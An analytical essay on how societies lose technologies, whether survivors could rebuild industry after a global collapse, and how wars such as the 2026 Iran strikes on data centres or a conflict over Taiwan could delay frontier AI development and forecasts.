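Japan is the most famous case of a society that supposedly chose to give up a technology. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, Japanese smiths soon copied them, and within a few decades armies were using them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa family unified the country in the early 1600s, the government restricted gunmaking and production fell. The writer Noel Perrin argued in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) that the warrior class had returned to the sword, partly because guns let a peasant kill a trained swordsman.

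Later historians doubt that Japan's turn away from guns was much of a choice. The civil wars had ended, so lords needed fewer new guns, just as they needed fewer new castles. They kept guns in their armouries, and gunnery schools continued to teach. Villagers also owned many guns, which they used to keep boar and deer off their crops. Japan made fewer guns and improved them little for two centuries, but it never lost the ability to make them.

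Ming China came closer to losing a technology deliberately. After 1433 the court ended the voyages of the admiral Zheng He, and it later stopped building his largest ships, whose size historians still dispute. Only the state had a use for such ships, so its decision was enough to end the craft of building them. The Tokugawa government could not have ended gunmaking so easily, because farmers wanted guns too. Abandonment is probably most complete when a technology has a single customer, and that customer's decision to stop buying has much the same effect as losing the customer for any other reason.

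### Fogbank and industrial technology

In the 2000s, the United States had to relearn how to make a secret material code-named Fogbank, used in the W76 warheads on submarine-launched Trident missiles. American plants made it in the 1980s and then stopped. When the government wanted to refurbish the warheads, it could no longer produce the material. A Government Accountability Office report, quoted in Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed government labs forgot how to make parts*, found that the weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the expert staff had retired or left. Edwards (2009), in *How the US forgot how to make Trident missiles*, put the delay at a year or more and the cost at $69 million.

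Better records might not have been enough. Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, later explained that modern workers had been cleaning one ingredient too well, which removed an impurity the material needed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written that down. Secrecy also limited how many people could learn the process. Arms Control Wonk (2008) quotes a contractor's description of a material, probably Fogbank, whose composition, use and manufacture were all classified.

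Some people cited the loss of Fogbank as a reason to design new warheads. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the campaign group Nukewatch, correctly counters that production resumed once the government made it a priority. But the government still had chemists, working factories and old samples. A society that had lost its power supply and half its engineers would have found it much harder to restart production.

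Writing and large numbers of practitioners protect most industrial skills. In Henrich's terms, manuals and training reduce α. If they cut α/β from 7 to 5, the threshold falls from 616 learners to about 83. Millions of people can weld or wire a house, so those skills would almost certainly survive even if most of the population died. Processes that only a few dozen people understand are the most vulnerable.

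Specialisation leaves each skill with fewer people, so a society can lose more of its technology when its population falls. In *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023) simulated two populations of 1,000 people. One shared a single body of knowledge and accumulated about 2,850 tools. The other was divided into ten guilds with separate tools and accumulated about 3,540. When both shrank to 200 people, the unspecialised population kept about 850 tools (30 percent). The specialised one kept only about 170 (5 percent), because each guild had just 20 members, too few to replace the tools they forgot.

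The simulation has no books, and its guilds learn nothing from one another, so its percentages are not forecasts for modern industry, where an engineer can often learn a neighbouring trade. But modern industry has the same basic problem. Suppose a machine needs parts from 200 specialised suppliers, and each has a 99 percent chance of keeping its skills through a disaster. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 200 will keep them is only about 13 percent. Manufacturers could replace some missing parts with cruder ones, so they would probably fall back on older, simpler machines before they lost the machine altogether. The most advanced products, such as modern computer chips, have the least room for crude substitutes.

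### Losing a technique in one region or everywhere

Most of the techniques in these cases survived somewhere else. Potters in Gaul kept using the wheel after potters in Britain had given it up, and Gaul still had masons for Biscop to hire. Linear B disappeared completely, and nobody could read it again until 1952, but writing continued in Egypt and the Near East.

Contact with people who still have a skill can also prevent its loss. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* reports on simulations of scattered camps over the past 120,000 years. Even when food was scarce and the population small, the simulated groups could keep useful techniques as long as they picked them up from distant groups at least as fast as they lost them.

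A technique that several regions use is unlikely to disappear everywhere unless something like a global war strikes them all at once. But modern industry has many steps that only one region, or even one firm, can perform. If that region or firm loses the ability, nobody else has it, and anyone who wants it back has to reconstruct it from documents, surviving machines and the remaining specialists' memories.

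## Whether survivors would rebuild an industrial society

After a global collapse, survivors would have to recover many lost techniques at once, with no intact society to teach them. They would first have to stay alive, then restore farming, then rebuild industry, and finally return to today's level of technology.

If a catastrophe killed 99.9 percent of people and left 8 million alive, MacAskill would put the chance that humanity eventually regains today's level at well over 95 percent. That estimate requires high confidence in every stage, because failure at any one would prevent recovery. If all four stages were equally hard, survivors would need about a 98.7 percent chance of getting through each to have a 95 percent chance of getting through them all. Anyone who gives the return of industry an 80 percent chance can put the chance of full recovery no higher than 80 percent.

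### Surviving the first years

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez considered three hypothetical catastrophes and asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation. She defines collapse as nearly all the world's industrial farming, power, water, transport, communications and government failing at the same time for more than six months.

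In the mildest case, a pandemic kills half of humanity but leaves infrastructure and the climate unharmed. Rodriguez considers extinction "exceedingly unlikely" in this case, and doubts that the 4 billion survivors would let infrastructure fail everywhere. But Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilisation, is among those who think that losing half the population, or even less, would probably cause collapse.

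Rodriguez calls extinction "very unlikely" after a nuclear war that wrecked infrastructure, cooled the climate and killed 90 percent of people, leaving 800 million alive. She calls it "fairly unlikely" after a war with both nuclear and biological weapons that killed 99.99 percent, leaving 800,000. She thinks extinction would become more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, even if the catastrophe did no other damage.

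Survivors would first live on the food left in shops and grain stores. In the pandemic case, Rodriguez estimates that these supplies would feed billions of people for several months to a year. She gave a much shorter estimate in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), where she said the world's grain, shared equally, might last a week or two. A commenter on Rodriguez's post points out that her source measures stocks at the end of the year, and that they are only about half as large just before the northern harvest.

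Food stocks would last longer if the catastrophe killed more people. Suppose the world's stocks would feed everyone alive today for six months. If a nuclear war destroyed 55 percent of them, as Rodriguez assumes, and killed 90 percent of people, the remaining food would last the survivors about 27 months, or half that if the war came just before the harvest. A nuclear winter could last up to ten years, so survivors would depend on fishing and on farms in less affected places, such as Australia, New Zealand and perhaps parts of South America and central Africa. In the models Rodriguez cites, temperatures fall by 10 to 30°C in the northern hemisphere and by 5 to 10°C in the southern.

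Most city dwellers do not know how to feed themselves without shops. European explorers have starved in places where local people lived well, as Burke and Wills's expedition did in Australia. But Rodriguez estimates that 1 to 2 billion people are subsistence farmers. If 90 percent of them died and only a tenth of the survivors could keep farming, at least 10 million people would still be growing their own food.

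Sociologists have found that people mostly cooperate after earthquakes and hurricanes. Rodriguez doubts that they would if nobody expected help to arrive. In the pandemic case, she expects fighting and hunger to cut the 4 billion survivors to between 10 and 100 million. She thinks the violence would then mostly stop, because sharing would be safer than fighting once there was enough for everyone. This is plausible, but it requires groups to trust one another. Two villages that feared each other could keep fighting even after food became plentiful, just as fear can push two nuclear powers into war.

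Rodriguez estimates that a population would need at least 100 to 1,000 people to recover. The lower figure comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who noted that groups of about seventy seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas. That figure mainly concerns genetic diversity, and a commenter on Rodriguez's post points out that a population must also be large enough to survive natural disasters. Smaller bands would have to find one another and merge. If 800,000 people lived in evenly spread bands of ten, each band would have to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Rodriguez thinks many bands would meet within a generation, though fear of disease might keep some apart.

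Her main reason for optimism is that every group of survivors would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. Suppose the 800,000 survivors live in 80 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 90 percent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all 80 die out is 0.9⁸⁰, or about 1 in 5,000. If each group had a 99 percent chance of dying out, the chance of losing all 80 would be 45 percent, but she finds that figure too pessimistic.

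The result depends heavily on each group's survival being independent of the others', as she acknowledges. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of something that would kill every group, such as a pathogen that persists in wild animals, and that otherwise each group has an 89 percent chance of dying out. Each group's overall chance of dying out is still about 90 percent, but the chance of extinction rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 10.

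A commenter on Rodriguez's post found a different problem. In the pandemic case, she starts this calculation with 4 billion people and finds it implausible that 99 percent of large groups would be wiped out. But she also expects about 99 percent of those people to die in the struggle for food, so the calculation should start with the people who survive it. This weakens her argument more than her conclusion, because she expects humanity to survive even in her worst case, and even 10 million people would be more than twelve times as many as in that case.

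Rodriguez does not estimate how likely any of these catastrophes is. She also leaves out the possibilities that survivors suffer a second catastrophe, stagnate for centuries before going extinct, or end up in a permanent dystopia. She calls the work a first step, and she spent only an hour or two on some parts, including violence. Even so, there is better evidence for this stage than for the later ones, because people lived in small groups without industry for nearly all of human history.

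### Restoring farming

Farming would probably return wherever the climate allowed it. Peoples in several parts of the world invented it independently within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, about 11,700 years ago. Survivors would start far ahead of them, with domestic animals, improved crops and the knowledge that farming works. Many commercial hybrids do not breed true, so survivors would need to choose their seed carefully, but older varieties are still kept on small farms and in seed banks.

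Dartnell's book explains how to raise yields without a chemical industry. Wood ash supplies potassium, manure supplies nitrogen, and crushed bones supply phosphorus. Rodriguez, drawing on his work, estimates that with crop rotation and simple machines one farm worker could support five other people, roughly what British farming achieved before industrialisation. Those five could work as smiths, builders or teachers.

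A nuclear winter would delay this by years, but severe global warming could hinder it for much longer. In 2022, Rodriguez said she had come to think lasting stagnation somewhat more likely than before, mainly because temperatures might not return to today's level for hundreds of thousands of years. Farming began in an unusually stable climate, and harvests might be too unreliable to support towns in a hotter, more erratic one.

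Warming would have to ruin farming nearly everywhere to prevent recovery altogether. People now grow crops from the equator to northern Canada, and a few million survivors could pick the best land. Unless warming goes well beyond what most scientists expect this century, it is more likely to change where farming restarts than to stop it from restarting.

### Regaining industry

The return of industry is much harder to judge, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Some historians think that a growing population with money to spend was enough to start it, and that Rome or medieval China could have industrialised with better luck. Others think it also required colonies and cheap coal. A third group believes that eighteenth-century Britain had a rare combination of high wages, cheap energy, educated inventors and a culture that valued experiment. If they are right, survivors could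 farm for tens of thousands of years without an industrial revolution.

The Industrial Revolution happened only once, but that is weaker evidence against a second one than it seems, because Britain's machines spread so quickly that no other region had time to industrialise independently. China under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127) may have come close, with blast furnaces, the magnetic compass and water-powered textile machinery, before growth stalled in the thirteenth century. But its example also suggests that a society can have many of the ingredients for industrialisation and still not industrialise.

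The timing of the first industrial revolution offers a little more evidence. People had been farming for nearly 12,000 years when Britain industrialised. If the average wait for an industrial revolution were 10,000 years, the chance of one happening within those 12,000 years would be about 70 percent. If the average were 100,000 years, it would be about 11 percent. The evidence therefore favours the shorter wait by roughly six to one. Someone who already had good reasons to think the longer wait ten times as likely would still consider it more likely than the shorter one.

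Unlike the farmers of the past, survivors would know that engines and electric light are possible, which would be a great advantage. Japan shows how much this can help. It had almost no modern industry in 1868, but within about fifty years it was building its own locomotives and battleships. However, Japan could buy machines and hire engineers from abroad, while survivors of a global collapse would have only ruins and books to work from.

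Many books would survive. Rodriguez counted about 2.6 million libraries worldwide. Some 80,000 are in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where paper can last for centuries. Books would teach germ theory and crop rotation fairly well, but they would be much less useful for crafts that depend on tacit knowledge, and useless if the survivors' descendants stopped learning to read.

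Dartnell proposes starting with simple techniques that make harder ones possible. A potter can build a crude kiln, use it to fire better bricks, and build a hotter kiln from those. Roasting limestone, chalk or seashells gives quicklime, which is used in mortar and sewage treatment. Heating wood in a sealed container and cooling the vapour yields methanol for fuel, acetone for explosives and pitch for waterproofing.

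Some of this has worked in practice. In the 1980s a machinist built a complete metalworking shop, starting with clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal. Prisoners in the Second World War made radios from razor blades and pencils, and civilians in the Bosnian War put car alternators in rivers to generate electricity. But all of these people used things an industrial society had already made, and none of them had to produce metal from ore.

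Leftover goods might even slow recovery. A commenter on Rodriguez's post argues that a scavenging economy keeps shrinking, teaches few useful skills and rewards warlords who control the best ruins. The commenter notes that in parts of the former Soviet Union, owners could earn more by selling a factory for scrap than by running it. This is a good reason not to count every surviving warehouse as a benefit. The objection weakens as the ruins empty and people have to make things again, but those who remember how may have died by then.

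Rodriguez estimated how long reindustrialisation would take in an unfinished draft, which she warned was likely to be substantially wrong in places. She started with a gap of 500 to 30,000 years between farming and industry. She then judged that surviving goods, books, people and institutions would make the process 3 to 90 times faster, which gave a range of about 100 to 3,700 years. If Britain's industrialisation was a stroke of luck, her range became 1,000 to 33,000 years.

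The largest part of the speed-up comes from institutions and values, such as property rights and respect for science. She estimated that these would speed up recovery by a factor of 5 to 10, but called the estimate very speculative. Without it, her other factors put recovery at between about half and nine times the original speed. The draft therefore offers little evidence that recovery would be quick unless these institutions survive.

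She also gave humanity a 97 to 99.99 percent chance of recovering before a natural disaster, such as an asteroid impact, wiped it out. She reached this estimate by comparing the time industry would take to return with the natural extinction rate of the genus *Homo*, which is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year. The comparison is good evidence that humanity would have plenty of time, but it assumes that industry would return if people lasted long enough, so it doesn't help establish whether a society could remain without industry indefinitely.

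### Fuel and metals

Bostrom worried in 2002 that earlier generations had taken the easiest coal, oil and ores, and this is the best-known argument that a collapse could be permanent. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* compares the problem to an apple tree. As one commenter explains the comparison, people need tall ladders to reach the high apples, and the ladders are harder to rebuild once the low apples are gone.

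Early British miners dug shallow coal seams, and when deeper pits flooded, they pumped out the water with steam engines that burned coal. Survivors with no shallow coal would need such pumps to reach the coal that fuels them. A Happier World, a video channel that summarised MacAskill's chapter on collapse, reports that easily accessible coal is disappearing fast, and that without it a population of 80 million would find it extremely hard to industrialise. This is another reason to stop burning coal soon.

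Reaching the remaining coal would be a bigger problem for survivors than the amount left. The world now mines around 9 billion tonnes of coal a year, about 900 times the roughly 10 million tonnes that Britain mined in 1800. Some of the remaining coal lies in open-cast mines, where machines have already removed the rock above the seam. Survivors might dig there with hand tools if the pits had not flooded and were close enough to where people lived.

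Charcoal could replace coal in some uses, and Brazil still smelts part of its iron with charcoal. Britain turned to coal partly because wood was scarce, but a small population would have far more forest per person. The world has about 4 billion hectares of forest, or roughly half a hectare per person. A population of 80 million would have 50 hectares each. Wood is bulky and trees grow slowly, so charcoal would suit scattered ironworks better than a large industrial city.

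Wind and water could supply electricity once people could make or salvage generators. Rodriguez cites a traditional windmill that produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year after researchers fitted it with a generator. That would be very useful to a village, but the average American's way of life takes about 90,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year. A society could probably begin to industrialise on wood, wind and water, but it would need to build on a huge scale to reach today's level.

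The argument from depletion is much weaker for metals than for coal, because mining has brought iron and copper to the surface without destroying them. A ruined city would contain far more metal than most ores, and it would already be refined. Survivors could even reuse aluminium, which melts at about 660°C, although nobody could produce it cheaply before the late nineteenth century. Steel rusts and mixed alloys are hard to separate, so the supply would get worse over time. Phosphorus would be harder to recover, because much of what farmers spread on fields washes away, but mineable deposits remain.

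Together, these replies make it unlikely that a shortage of materials alone would prevent recovery, but more expensive fuel could still delay it considerably. If the population grew faster than output, people would be no richer and would have little to spare for building machines. An industrial revolution that already depended on luck could fail for that reason.

### Reaching today's level again

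A society could regain steam engines and fall far short of today's technology, which depends on a huge number of specialists. Population growth therefore matters more at this stage than at any other. Wiblin and Harris quote Rodriguez's calculation that at 2.2 percent a year, the peak rate of the 1960s, a population grows about tenfold in a century, which would make up a loss of 90 percent. At the rate she gives for farming societies, the same recovery would take about 240 years.

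The second figure implies growth of almost 1 percent a year. Before industrialization, the world's farming population grew by less than 0.1 percent a year on average, and at 0.1 percent a tenfold increase takes about 2,300 years. Populations can grow faster where land is plentiful. Settlers in colonial North America doubled their numbers about every 25 years, partly through immigration. Survivors with empty fields and basic hygiene might grow in number nearly as fast.

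In the essay *Depopulation and Longtermism*, the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears question whether the population would grow at all. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, and nothing guarantees that they would rise after a disaster. If they stayed low, there would be fewer inventors and smaller markets, and technology could stop advancing. But groups that had more children would make up a larger share of each generation, and modern contraceptives would soon run out. Low birth rates are therefore a more serious problem for a society that has partly recovered than for one that has gone back to subsistence farming.

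Populations have recovered from past disasters at very different speeds. According to A Happier World, Hiroshima regained its population within a decade of the atomic bomb, Europe needed about two centuries after the Black Death, and the city of Rome did not pass its ancient peak until the 1930s. Hiroshima had help from the rest of Japan, so its recovery shows how quickly people can rebuild when the surrounding country still functions. After a global collapse, most cities' recovery may be closer to Rome's.

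### What the estimates assume

Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), said in a comment on A Happier World's video that he considers both extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse unlikely, but does not rule either out. He thinks it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

The estimates answer different questions, and each depends on its own assumptions.

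| Source | Estimate | Conditional on |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez | Extinction within a generation exceedingly unlikely | Half of people die, with no damage to infrastructure or climate |
| Rodriguez | Extinction within a generation very unlikely | 90% die, with damaged infrastructure and severe cooling |
| Rodriguez | Extinction within a generation fairly unlikely | 99.99% die, with damaged infrastructure and temporary cooling |
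| Hanson | Today's population and productivity return within 20,000 years | About 100 people survive close together, and later grow as fast as early farmers did |
| Rodriguez, unfinished draft | Industry returns in 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 | People restore farming quickly, and what survives speeds up progress 3 to 90 times |
| Rodriguez, interview | Recovery takes a couple of thousand years at most | Survivors know what is possible and have objects to copy |
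| MacAskill | Well over 95% chance that today's level eventually returns | 99.9% die, with no time limit |
| Belfield | Unrecoverable collapse unlikely but possible | A global collapse of no particular size |

MacAskill's estimate has no time limit, so it allows for a recovery that takes thousands of years. Rodriguez's three judgements about extinction support his figure only for the first stage, because her analysis would count it as a success if humanity survived as farmers for ever, while his would count that as a failure.

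There is less historical evidence for each successive stage of recovery. There are many cases of small groups surviving and several independent inventions of farming, but only one Industrial Revolution, and nobody has ever had to repeat it after industry disappeared worldwide. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on that subject, notes that unprecedented events bring deep uncertainty and problems of method, which also applies to rebuilding an industrial society.

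Even a complete explanation of why Britain industrialised would not show whether survivors would industrialise again. They would have books and scrap metal that were not available to the British in 1700, but not the same shallow coal or, perhaps, the same stable climate. No historical case shows what the combined effect of these differences would be.

Experiments could answer some narrower questions. Rodriguez suggests giving people a survival guide and basic camping supplies, then seeing whether they could light a fire and gather a meal. Engineers could similarly test whether groups without specialist training could make steel or a working generator from scrap, using only printed manuals. If most groups failed after months of trying, researchers would have to lower the estimates that rely on surviving books.

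## How war or collapse would delay AI development

A society that took centuries to rebuild its industry would wait at least as long for advanced AI. Smaller disasters could delay AI too, because it depends on a few suppliers that nobody could quickly replace. A war where these suppliers operate could stop most production of AI chips while factories, farms and power stations elsewhere kept running.

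### What frontier AI needs

Frontier AI systems are the most capable ones at any given time. To train one, a company runs tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. It then needs more chips to run the model for its users. The work takes a lot of capital and depends on a fairly small number of specialists.

Companies such as Nvidia design the chips, but TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones in factories called fabs. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* puts Taiwan's share of the world's leading-edge chips above 90 percent. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, two of them South Korean, make almost all the fast memory that AI chips need.

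A regional war, a war over Taiwan and a global collapse would each remove different parts of this system. A war over Taiwan that turned nuclear could have the effects listed in the last column.

| What AI needs | War in a region such as the Gulf | War over Taiwan | Global collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Some materials become scarce | Most new supply stops | All new supply stops |
| Chipmaking machines | Little effect | Taiwan's machines stand idle or in ruins | No new machines or spare parts |
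| Data centres | Some destroyed | Most survive but cannot expand | Most stand idle |
| Electricity | Fuel costs more | Little effect outside the war zone | Grids fail almost everywhere |
| Capital | Investors avoid the region | AI investment probably crashes | Survivors put everything into food and shelter |
| Specialists | Few losses | Taiwan's chip engineers die, flee or refuse to work | Many die, and few can train successors |

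### What the Iran war damaged

In early March 2026, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption at the time as localised and limited. AWS divides each region into at least three separate zones, so that if one data centre fails, others can usually take over its work. But the zones in a region all lie within 100 kilometres of one another, so they protect customers less well against repeated air strikes than against a fire or a power cut.

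In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, which took the whole region offline. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that five months later AWS told customers it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three Emirati zones. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere. Reuters' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* adds that the Emirates are revising their plans for a large AI data-centre project and may spread out its buildings or put some of them underground.

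The data that AWS could not recover had no other copy. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are easy to protect from this kind of loss. A trillion weights at one byte each fit on a one-terabyte drive, so a company can keep copies on several continents, but it cannot copy the chips that run the model.

The war also affected chipmakers thousands of kilometres away. Iranian strikes shut down Ras Laffan, the Qatari gas complex that supplied about a third of the world's helium. Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers and lithography machines, find leaks in vacuum chambers and carry reactive chemicals. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* reported that helium prices rose by 40 to 100 percent and that there was no practical substitute for helium in any of these uses.

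Taiwan was badly exposed because it bought nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*. Its dependence grew even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine had cut helium and neon supplies in 2022. South Korea had responded to that shortage by looking for more suppliers, but it still got about 65 percent of its helium from Qatar, as Jacobs reports in *Drone strikes halt a third of the world's helium supply*. It also bought 90 percent of its bromine, another chipmaking material, from Israel.

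Chipmakers had some protection from the helium shortage because they could outbid nearly any other user (Small, 2026, *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry*), and TSMC said in March that it expected no significant short-term effect. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). In November, *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (Marketplace, 2026) reported that about 30 percent of the world's supply was still missing. But the shortage was mainly a problem of price and transport, because other countries still had helium to sell.

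### What a war over Taiwan would remove

American helium can replace Qatari helium, but no other country has spare fabs that could replace Taiwan's and make Nvidia's best chips in the numbers AI companies want. Taiwan's share of all chips is less clear, though for AI its share of leading-edge chips matters most. The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees* reports that Taiwan's foreign ministry claims about 60 percent of the world's semiconductors, while Jacobs cites industry figures that give Taiwan and South Korea together about 36 percent. The higher figure may count only chips made under contract for other companies.

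An invasion could stop the chip fabs without destroying them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists several ways this could happen. Engineers could refuse to work for the occupiers. Foreign suppliers could withhold gases and spare parts, or remotely disable the machines' software. China could also keep the chips for itself. Even a peaceful takeover might frighten off the investors who would have paid for the next fabs.

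Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect other manufacturers to need years to fill the gap, because their fabs are already busy and a chip designed for one company's process needs reworking for another's. The United States is building fabs partly for this reason. Jacobs writes in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that current projects should raise American capacity by about half by 2030, but that would still be only about 10 percent of world output. The Straits Times notes that even chips made in America have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the final stage of production.

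A confidential 2022 industry study estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut American output by 11 percent and China's by 16 percent, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. A slump that deep would leave investors with much less money for AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that American patent applications fell by more than 40 percent in the Great Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s, though inventors still produced a great deal in the 1930s.

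China would also suffer badly, which is one reason to doubt that it will attack. American intelligence agencies, quoted in The Straits Times, say that Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and have no fixed timetable for unification. This is only mildly reassuring, because plans can change and a blockade could stop chip shipments without an invasion.

### What would keep working

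Chips that AI companies had already installed would keep working after the fabs stopped. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody could replace them, 59 percent would still run after five years. But if the fabs had kept running and the world's stock of chips had doubled every year, it would have reached 32 times its original size by then. People would still have AI, but they would lose the growth in computing power that has driven much of its progress.

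Research would also continue. Existing models could still write code and answer questions, and published methods would remain available. Engineers short of chips would have a strong reason to get more out of each one, which could make up for part of the loss. But they find many of these improvements by running large experiments, so progress in methods would probably slow too.

A global collapse would leave survivors with far less electricity for computing. The converted windmill that Rodriguez cites supplied about 5.7 kilowatts on average. A server with eight of the AI chips that were standard in 2023 can draw about 10 kilowatts, and a frontier data centre contains thousands of such servers. The windmill could power about a hundred laptops, some of which might hold small AI models that survivors could use until the laptops wore out.

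Papers and textbooks would last longer than the machines, but instructions for training a model are useless without chips. Chipmaking also depends heavily on knowledge that engineers have not written down, which would be lost when they died. The delay would therefore include the time needed to restore industry and then relearn chipmaking. About 75 years passed between the first transistor, in 1947, and the release of ChatGPT. Survivors who knew what was possible might repeat that progress faster, but they would have fewer people and less money.

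### How forecasts treat disruption

Many AI forecasts deliberately leave out these dangers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the research group AI Impacts asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined answers of 1,714 researchers gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. The condition is sensible, since AI researchers have no special knowledge of war, but quoting 2047 as an unconditional prediction ignores the possibility that a war or a pandemic comes first.

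If the yearly chance of a disabling catastrophe were 0.5 percent, the chance of getting from 2023 to 2047 without one would be about 89 percent. A rough correction would then lower the 50 percent chance of such AI by 2047 to between 44 and 50 percent. It would stay above 44 percent because such AI could arrive before a catastrophe. This change is small compared with the researchers' own uncertainty, since their date for a 50 percent chance moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

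Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explicitly included disruption when they estimated the chance that, by 2043, AI would be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and be in use on a large scale. They split this outcome into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
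| AI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| Engineers make good robots cheaply and in large numbers | 60% |
| Industry massively expands the supply of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not cause too long a delay | 70% |
| AI does not itself cause too long a delay | 90% |
| War does not cause too long a delay | 70% |
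| Pandemics do not cause too long a delay | 90% |
| Economic depression does not cause too long a delay | 95% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely" multiplies the probabilities of the steps it considers necessary and arrives at 0.4 percent. It puts the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40 percent and the chance that such a war would delay AI past the deadline at 75 percent, so the chance that war derails AI development is 30 percent. It gives natural and engineered pandemics a 5 percent chance each of derailing it. It puts the chance of a depression over twenty years at 10 percent and assumes that half of depressions would cause too long a delay.

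The estimated chance of avoiding derailment by war, pandemics or economic depression is about 60 percent. Removing all three risks would raise the final estimate only from 0.4 to 0.7 percent, so the low estimate comes mainly from the other seven steps.

Critics of this method object that almost any long list of uncertain steps produces a tiny number. Ten steps with an 80 percent chance each give only 11 percent. Multiplying the figures is valid if each one assumes that every earlier step succeeded, but people find it hard to estimate them that way. For example, if researchers had already found very efficient algorithms, AI would be cheaper to run and would need fewer chips, so the later steps would be much easier. In the extreme case, two steps with a 50 percent chance each always succeed or fail together, and the chance that both succeed is 50 percent instead of 25.

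A fixed list can also miss other routes to the same result. AI that was too expensive for most jobs might still be worth using for research, and could then help make itself cheaper. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of these problems and mention the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying six stages of 50 percent each. They reply that their steps are general enough to cover different routes, and that they did adjust for success in earlier steps, for example by assuming that companies would build chip factories much faster than today.

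These objections apply strongly to the technical steps but only weakly to the three kinds of disruption. A war could cause a depression, so the two are not independent. But even if every depression that delayed AI came from a war, the combined chance of avoiding derailment would rise only from 60 to 63 percent. Success at the earlier steps also makes war harder to avoid. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimate of the chance of war because a country about to fall permanently behind might attack.

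The chance of a war that delays AI past the deadline has fallen from 30 to about 25 percent since 2023, because no war over Taiwan has begun and fewer years remain. The original estimate was a 40 percent chance of war over twenty years, or about 2.5 percent a year. At the same yearly rate, the chance over the remaining sixteen years is about 34 percent.

The Iran war also tested their claim that a war involving the United States or Taiwan would probably delay such AI by years. The United States was fighting, and the war destroyed data centres and cut off a source of helium, which is vital to chipmaking, but chipmakers could still buy it elsewhere. A war's location therefore seems to matter more than whether the United States takes part.

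The expected date of AGI has changed the most. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back at older AGI forecasts, says that even 2043 "now feels on the late side". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advised anyone who expected AGI within 5 or 10 years to reduce the derailment figures substantially, because a war cannot delay AGI that has already arrived.

### How the date changes the risk

If the yearly chance of a disabling catastrophe is h, the chance that at least one happens within T years is

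1 − (1 − h)^T

In July 2026 the forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus for the first general AI system was October 2032, about six years away. Experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 gave a median date of 2050, about 24 years away. They used a more demanding definition, and their date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. If h is 0.5 percent a year, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is about 3 percent over six years and 11 percent over 24. People who expect AGI soon therefore have much less reason to expect a catastrophe to delay it.

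The 0.5 percent is an assumption, and the right figure depends on what counts as disabling. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders imply a 2.5 percent annual chance of severe war, or 14 percent over six years, but many such wars would leave most of the world's industry intact.

The calculation also assumes that the yearly risk is the same whenever AGI arrives. If a six-year race towards AGI raised the yearly risk from 0.5 to 2 percent, the chance of a catastrophe during the race would be 11 percent, about the same as during 24 years at 0.5 percent. The shorter timeline reduces the total risk only if the race makes each year less than about four times as dangerous.

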